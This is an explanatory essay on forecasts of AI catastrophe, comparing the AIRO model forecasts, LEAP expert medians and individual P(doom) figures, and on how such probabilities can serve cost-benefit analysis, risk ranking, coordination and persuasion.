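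Alexander suggests doing this by asking many conditional questions that include possible common causes, such as the accident in this example. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for a human panel, but an AI can forecast them all at a higher cost. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important cause.

In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which lets them score causal forecasts directly. The game is much simpler than the world, but it could show how much a model's accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

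### Distant dates and rare events

The Metaculus Cup has a forecasting horizon of about four months. In its spring 2026 tournament for bots, Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly.

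Developers can improve a bot's forecasts on short-range questions by repeatedly having it forecast past events using only information from before they happened. This is much harder for distant dates. A fair test of a 25-year forecast from 2001 needs a model with no knowledge of anything since, but today's models learned from text that describes what happened. Alur and colleagues call this problem foreknowledge bias and warn that a search tool can also reveal later information by accident. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that researchers have not yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaks or chance.

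Testing a model on rare events also requires a great many of them. ForecastBench includes improbable events, since half its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But AIRO's forecast for the next 12 months is 0.01%, and a model's record on events with a 3% chance is little evidence of whether it can distinguish a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance.

AI models may overestimate such risks. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 60% to events with a true chance of about 85%. They attribute this to training that uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers. If the same bias affected AIRO's 6%, their correction (multiplying the log odds by √3) would reduce it to about 0.8%, a large enough difference to matter. But the correction comes from ordinary questions, and nobody knows whether it applies to a forecast of catastrophe.

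### Four models are not four opinions

Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters, according to the formula for correlated errors. AIRO's models probably share many errors, because two companies built all four, largely from the same public text, and any model that looks up the news will find much the same reports.

The wide range of the four models' answers doesn't rule out a shared error, because the range reflects only the errors that differ between models. If a mistaken assumption in the training text doubles all four forecasts, they will still differ, and readers won't be able to detect the assumption by comparing them.

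People and AI models can also make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI superforecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If mathematicians confirm the solution that OpenAI announced in September, both groups will have badly underestimated AI's chances. This matters for AIRO because forecasts of AI catastrophe depend partly on how fast AI improves.

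Adding more models does not guarantee an accurate combined forecast. In the summer tournament that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Weak forecasters among the 274 may explain much of this poor result.

The models have also had access to human estimates of the risks they are forecasting. AIRO's figures for 2100 are 12.3% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 19% for one from any cause. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' medians on nearly the same questions were 12% and 20%, and those have been public since 2023. The match may be a coincidence, since so many estimates have been published that AIRO was likely to land near some of them, and its figures are well above the newer expert panel's 5% and 10% for 2100. Still, the models may be repeating the 2022 experts' estimates, and this would need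 to be checked before treating their forecasts as independent confirmation.

Copying also passes on errors. The institute's launch post for AIRO repeats the mistake of treating Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction. A model that finds the post will get this error from a forecasting institute. Later models may also learn from AIRO's own figures, which are now online.

### Taking the human numbers away

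To test whether a model is using judgement or repeating published human forecasts, researchers could ask it the same questions with and without those forecasts. Blocking the forecasts from its search results wouldn't be enough, because the model may have memorised them in training. A full test would need a second model, trained on the same text with the forecasts removed.

Researchers could measure part of the effect more cheaply by showing a model invented forecasts. Suppose it answers 2% when told that experts said 1%, and 9% when told that they said 20%. The weight it gives to the experts is then

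$$w = \frac{9\% - 2\%}{20\% - 1\%} \approx 37\%$$

ForecastBench already runs the first kind of comparison, on market questions. The institute gives its own baseline models the same questions with and without a recent market price. Dominus reports the median scores on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Models without the market price | 51.5 |
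| Models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |

Nearly all the models' apparent skill came from the human market price, and they would have done better by copying it. The test is harsh because the baseline models lack the tools of the best systems, but it isn't clear that the stronger entrants avoid the problem. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, including the superforecasters' median, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

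There is also evidence that good systems add information the crowd's forecast lacks. Alur and colleagues improved on market prices by combining them with their system's forecasts, which wouldn't work if the system only repeated the price. FutureSearch bets on the market Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price, and its $100,000 portfolio grew 6% from June to September. According to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's system gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election a 40% chance early on, when the consensus was about 30%. One election and one summer's profit prove very little, but a system that only copied the consensus could not have produced either result.

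All these comparisons use short-range questions with known answers, so they can show both whether a system relies on human forecasts and whether its own contribution improves accuracy. For a catastrophe in 2050, an experiment could show only whether the system relies on human forecasts. If a model that had never seen a human estimate also produced an estimate of 6%, that estimate would be independent, but nobody could yet tell whether it was accurate.

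## What can the collected numbers be used for?

Nobody can yet check a human or AI forecast of catastrophe in 2050, but people still use such forecasts in policy arguments. Whether that is a mistake depends on the use. A campaigner, a charitable foundation and a finance ministry could all cite the same 10% chance of catastrophe, but only the ministry, if it is weighing costs against benefits, needs the figure to be roughly right.

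### The argument of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and the next day Evan Hubinger posted an estimate of ">10%" for the chance that AI could kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes the next sentence of his post, where he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage made the headlines, but a regulator could do more with the sentence about the plan, because it can ask Anthropic for the plan.

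Later that week, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, a BBC presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he too put the chance of human extinction by AI, perhaps within ten years, above 10%. Hinton replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, and that nobody really knows how to estimate it. He was only declining to reject Hubinger's number. But NDTV's later article *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". A reader who collects both men's figures will then count Hubinger's estimate twice.

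Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). He later complained about Hinton's figure on a podcast, saying "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

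Hinton called his range of 10–20% more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He told the *Guardian* that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, not to make a prediction, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports.

Huang's and Hinton's numbers also conflict less than the coverage suggests. Huang's 0% was for 2030, while Hinton's 10–20% in the *Guardian* was for the coming decades. AIRO's median forecast for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 was 0.47%, which rounds to 0%. Huang and Hinton disagree about the years after 2030. Huang gave no number for those years, but he denies that AI poses any risk of extinction.

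Some people in the argument avoided percentages. Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. His wording is no easier to check than a percentage. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her objection applies to Christiano's "meaningful risk" as much as to Hinton's 10%.

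The news site Tom's Hardware compared the 10% with the New York Jets' chance of reaching the American football playoffs, which it put slightly higher. The comparison helps readers grasp the size of the number, but unlike the 10%, the Jets' odds are based on many past seasons and can be checked against the result in a few months.

NDTV said that not all estimates are "that alarming" before reporting that the MIT survey of 272 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The experts had put each of 18 risks above 10%, and their definition of catastrophe did not require any deaths. SMARTmania did better when it compared figures from employees of AI companies with the AI Impacts survey. It told readers how the interviewers had found the employees and that only about a tenth of the people invited to take the survey had replied.

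### Five figures side by side

Comparing forecasts fairly requires all the parts of each one. The table below lists the five figures that readers saw most often that autumn. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Who | Statistic | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | One researcher | Lower bound: 10% | September 2026 |
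| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | One chief executive | Single estimate: 25% | September 2025 |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Published AI researchers | Median: 10% (mean: 18.3%) | December 2024 |
| LEAP | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Panel of experts | Medians: 0.3%, 2%, 5% | May–June 2026 |
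| AIRO | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Four AI models | Medians: 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | September 2026 |

Only the LEAP and AIRO rows are close to comparable as they stand. They cover the same event and deadlines, and the forecasts were made three to four months apart. For the 2050 deadline, the models' median forecast is three times the experts'.

A different deadline can be adjusted for, if the reader is willing to assume something about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly risk. If the probability of the event within *t*₁ years is *P*₁, the probability within *t*₂ years is then

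$$P_2 = 1 - (1 - P_1)^{t_2/t_1}$$

LEAP's experts gave 5% by 2100, about 74.5 years after they answered. For 2050, which was about 24.5 years away, the formula gives

$$1 - 0.95^{24.5/74.5} \approx 1.7\%$$

Their actual median for 2050 was 2%. For 2030 the formula gives 0.3%, which matches their answer. So a reader with only the 2100 figure could have calculated the other two almost exactly.

The same method fails for AIRO. Starting from 12.3% by 2100, it gives 4.2% by 2050 and 0.8% by 2030, but the models' medians were 6% and 0.47%. The reason is easier to see if each set of medians is converted into an average yearly risk for each period:

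| Period | LEAP experts | AIRO models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2030 | 0.07% a year | 0.11% a year |
| 2031–2050 | 0.09% a year | 0.29% a year |
| 2051–2100 | 0.06% a year | 0.14% a year |

In the models' forecasts, the yearly risk is 0.01% for the first 12 months, grows almost thirtyfold, and then declines.

The yearly risk from AI is more likely to rise and then fall than to stay constant. The yearly risk from asteroids is about the same in every century, but the danger from AI comes mostly from systems that don't exist yet, and Hubinger himself rates the risk from today's models as low. If people build far more capable systems and survive the first decades with them, they will probably have learned something about controlling them.

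The yearly risk should also fall over time for a purely statistical reason. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to carry a yearly risk of 2% or no risk. The total risk is then 9.1% over ten years and 39% over 75 years. Extending the ten-year figure at a constant rate would give 51% over 75 years, which is too high because each year that people survive makes it more likely that AI carries no risk.

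Assuming a constant rate of risk can give misleading results. Under that assumption, Hubinger's 10% in ten years becomes 54% by 2100, a figure he never gave. Someone who thinks the risk is concentrated in the next decade would put the figure for 2100 much lower.

### Differences that no formula removes

The chance that a tenth of humanity dies can't be converted into the chance that everyone dies without knowing what share of such catastrophes leave no survivors, and people disagree about that share as much as about the risk itself. But anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth, so (leaving aside a very slow extinction) Hubinger must put the chance of an AI catastrophe on LEAP's definition above 10% within ten years. The yearly rates in the table above imply a median of about 0.8% for LEAP's experts over the same period and about 2% for the AIRO models. Hubinger's estimate is therefore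 at least 12 times the experts' median and about five times the models' figure.

The order doesn't help compare the AI Impacts and LEAP forecasts, because permanent disempowerment could happen without anyone dying. It doesn't help compare Amodei's 25% with other forecasts either, because he didn't say what "really, really badly" includes.

One person's estimate can be compared with the individual answers behind a survey's median. Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years implies at least as high a figure for extinction *or* disempowerment at any time. That would have put him among the 51% of AI Impacts respondents who answered 10% or more. The survey question had no deadline, so we can't tell from the answers whether he is more worried than most of them about the next decade.

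Nor can anyone bring the AI Impacts answers of December 2024 up to date without asking the same people again.

### Three uses and the precision they need

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), the working paper that preceded the Cambridge review of risk estimates, distinguishes three purposes for a probability. It can be used in a cost-benefit calculation, which requires an accurate number. It can help rank risks, which requires only the right order. It can also help groups coordinate, which requires only that enough people accept it, even if it is just an agreed upper or lower bound.

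They also separate use "in context", to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, from use "out of context", for instance to raise awareness or to justify more research. An estimate made for one purpose is easy to misapply to another. The usual example is the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the British government published in 2006. To justify valuing the distant future slightly less than the present, it assumed a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity would cease to exist. That assumption is harmless in a discount rate, but it compounds to 9.5% over a century, and people have since quoted this figure as an estimate of extinction risk, which the review did not attempt to measure.

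### Calculating costs and benefits

In 2025, the economist Charles Jones used extinction risk to estimate how much reducing it would be worth. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly US output per person. Jones also compared AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

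The result is proportional to the probability, so 2% gives $200,000 and 10% gives $1 million. This is the most demanding use of the numbers. The calculation also needs an estimate of how much of the risk a given amount of spending would remove, which is missing from all five rows of the table above. If spending would remove none of the risk, even a 50% risk would not justify it.

A single estimate of total risk also doesn't show which precautions to fund. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 5% would still have to choose between guarding laboratories against engineered viruses and testing models for signs that they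 evade control.

Some forecasts suit this kind of calculation much better. LEAP's experts also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The difference of $24 billion a year is a reasonable starting point for a cyber defence budget. These forecasts are in dollars, the experts can look at past losses, and in 2032 someone can check the forecast for whichever scenario occurred.

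### Ranking risks

The MIT survey's stated purpose was to help people prioritize among 24 AI risks. LEAP's experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, both from AI and from any cause. The institute divided the first estimate by the second for each expert. AI's median share of the risk was 67% if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow.

Rankings of risks are more robust than the probabilities behind them. If an expert exaggerates every risk threefold, the order and the shares stay the same. But people who study AI for a living could plausibly exaggerate only the risk from AI, which would inflate its share and could change the ranking. In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' medians were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If the true figure for AI were a third of theirs, its share would fall from 67% to 40%. AI might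 well still rank above nuclear war or pandemics individually, but it would no longer rank above all other causes combined.

The estimates in a ranking also have to come from the same people answering the same sort of question, as they do in the MIT survey and LEAP. If a list puts Hubinger's 10% for AI above a geologist's figure for volcanoes, the order may reflect only which of them is more cautious with numbers.

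Even a correct ranking of risks doesn't determine which to address first, because a smaller risk should get money first if there is a cheap way to reduce it.

### Getting groups to agree

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement, the best-known act of coordination on this subject, gave no probability, so people whose estimates ranged from 1% to 90% could all sign it. If it had included a percentage, the organisers would have lost people who thought the figure too high or too low.

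An organisation can also use a lower bound to set priorities. When the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, its then executive director, Holden Karnofsky, argued that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years. He said he had moderate confidence in the 10% figure and high confidence in a lower bound of 1%. His forecast was about AI progress, not disaster, and he concluded only that the chance was large enough for a foundation to start work early. That conclusion would have held even if his estimate had been several times too high or too low, and his colleagues didn't have to agree on a best estimate before they made grants.

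Governments have mostly been just as careful. In a 2023 paper, Britain's Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but noted that many experts thought it very unlikely. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which some 30 countries backed in January 2025, said that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly. It concluded from this disagreement that policymakers would have to act under uncertainty, and did not average the opinions into a single figure.

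A 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI included private estimates from staff at leading AI companies, who put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased, and it recommended emergency controls on AI development. No such incident happened, which is weak evidence against an estimate of 4% and slightly stronger evidence against one of 20%.

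Official risk tables need only rough probabilities. Britain's National Risk Register sorts acute risks into five bands of likelihood, including 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25%. LEAP's 0.3% and AIRO's 0.47% for 2030 fall in the same band, so a planner using these bands wouldn't have to choose between them, but the 2% and 6% for 2050 fall in different bands. The register's 2023 edition leaves AI out of the table because it classes AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk.

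### Tracking opinion

Forecasts can show whether opinion is moving even if the numbers are inaccurate. If a survey's wording always makes people name dates ten years too early, the error cancels out when one round is subtracted from the next. The AI Impacts surveys are the clearest example. In 2016 the researchers' answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, which was 45 years away. By December 2024, according to Portfolio, the gap had shrunk to 18 years.

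Individuals can also be followed this way if they answer the same question each time. Hinton told the BBC that he used to expect 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now thinks "maybe 10 years, maybe less", according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). His probabilities have changed much less. 凤凰网 traces his figure from about 10% in 2023 to a higher one a year later, and his range in October 2026 was still 10–20%. Someone who has shortened his timetable so sharply would probably raise his estimate of the danger too, unless he also thinks that people have become better at dealing with it. Or the range may simply mean "serious", as his comments to the *Guardian* suggest.

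Lists of P(doom) estimates are a poor substitute for asking people the same question repeatedly to see how their views change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (August 2025) draws on the lists kept by Wikipedia and PauseAI and gives 10–20% for Hinton and 46% for Christiano. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (September 2025) also draws on Wikipedia's list but gives 50% for both. A reader who treated the two papers as successive measurements would conclude that Hinton's estimate had more than doubled in a month.

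Hinton has said that his own estimate of the risk is above 50%, and that he lowers it to 10–20% to allow for the views of people he respects. The two figures measure different things, and each paper copied one of them.

### Finding where people disagree

When two forecasts differ, the percentages are useful mainly as a prompt to ask why. LEAP asked its forecasters for written reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules first.

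That disagreement is about politics as much as about machines, and it affects what a low forecast means. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters are predicting regulation that prevents the disaster, in which case their optimism is no argument against regulating. Suppose Dana thinks the risk is 20% without strict rules and 1% with them, and that strict rules are 90% likely. Her forecast is

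$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

Dana and Erik both put the risk at 2.9%, but Dana's forecast assumes that government rules will be in place, while Erik thinks the risk is the same whatever governments do. Dana would fight hard for the rules, and Erik would call them a waste of money. If a minister took Dana's 2.9% as a reason to drop the rules, her estimate would rise to 20%.

The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. At least some of the panel's low forecasts of catastrophe probably allow for such action, but the published medians don't show how many do.

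Forecasters can give similar numbers and still disagree. For this purpose, a forecast can be rough, but it is nearly useless without reasons.

### Persuading the public

Hinton openly uses his number to persuade. According to 凤凰网, he told the *Guardian* that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, and that the point of giving a number is to show that the risk is serious. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

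*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses several of the numbers in its proposal for a treaty. It cites estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Amodei, and quotes each man's description of the event he was estimating, which most newspapers left out. It also cites the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

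The proposal presents these figures as signs of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. The survey figure is weak support for that, because 62% of respondents gave the outcome less than a 10% chance. Whether they still saw a "significant threat" depends on whether a 5% chance counts as significant. The treaty's supporters need a stronger argument for halting the development of superintelligence than a count of worried researchers.

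Headlines leave out even more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 coverage that reported the earlier survey's median of 5% as a "5 percent chance" that AI could wipe out humanity. The coverage omitted disempowerment, which was also part of the event, and presented the median of a very wide range of answers as what "researchers think".

It isn't clear that seeing the numbers leads many people to act. SmarterArticles points out that in October 2025, eleven months before Hubinger's post, a majority of Americans told pollsters that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and they went on using chatbots. The public may have believed this for some time without knowing what to do about it, and they wouldn't learn that from another percentage. Harford wonders whether exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation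 about AI or to avoid one.

Persuasion requires less precision than any other use, because an inaccurate number can persuade as well as an accurate one. This also means that numbers used to persuade need the most careful wording. An economist who puts a wrong number into a calculation may notice that the result is absurd, but a newspaper reader has no similar way to catch the error.

### When 2% and 10% lead to the same choice

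Another reader of Hanania's article writes that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This is true of only some policies.

Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk, and that the catastrophe would do damage *L*. If the probability is *p*, the measure is worth its cost when *epL* is greater than *C*, so the threshold is

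$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL}$$

The figures below are invented. They are in years of world output and assume that the catastrophe would cost 50 years of output. The policy measures resemble some that the Los Angeles Times describes. California has set up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules.

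| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0.02 | 10% | 0.4% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Five-year pause | 1 | 40% | 5% | Reject | Adopt |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 80% | 25% | Reject | Reject |

Two officials who put the risk at 2% and 10% should both vote for the checks and against the ban. Their disagreement about the probability matters only if someone proposes a pause, because the 5% threshold for a pause lies between their estimates.

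If a third official thinks each of her colleagues is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean of their estimates, 6%, and vote for the pause. Only the mean matters in this kind of calculation, although the median is usually a better summary of what a group thinks. An official who trusted every AI Impacts respondent equally, and whose decision concerned the survey's broad event, should therefore use the mean of 18.3% rather than the headline median of 10%.

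In Hinton's car example, a small risk is enough to keep people out of the car because they lose little by staying at home. If a flood were coming up the road, most people would get in despite the risk. Much of the argument between Hinton and Huang is about how much the world would lose by going slowly with AI, which surveys of extinction risk don't measure.

The damage *L* is also open to dispute. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might put it at 500 years of output instead of 50, which would cut every threshold to a tenth. The officials would then agree about the pause, which becomes worthwhile at 0.5%, but disagree about the ban, which does so at 2.5%.
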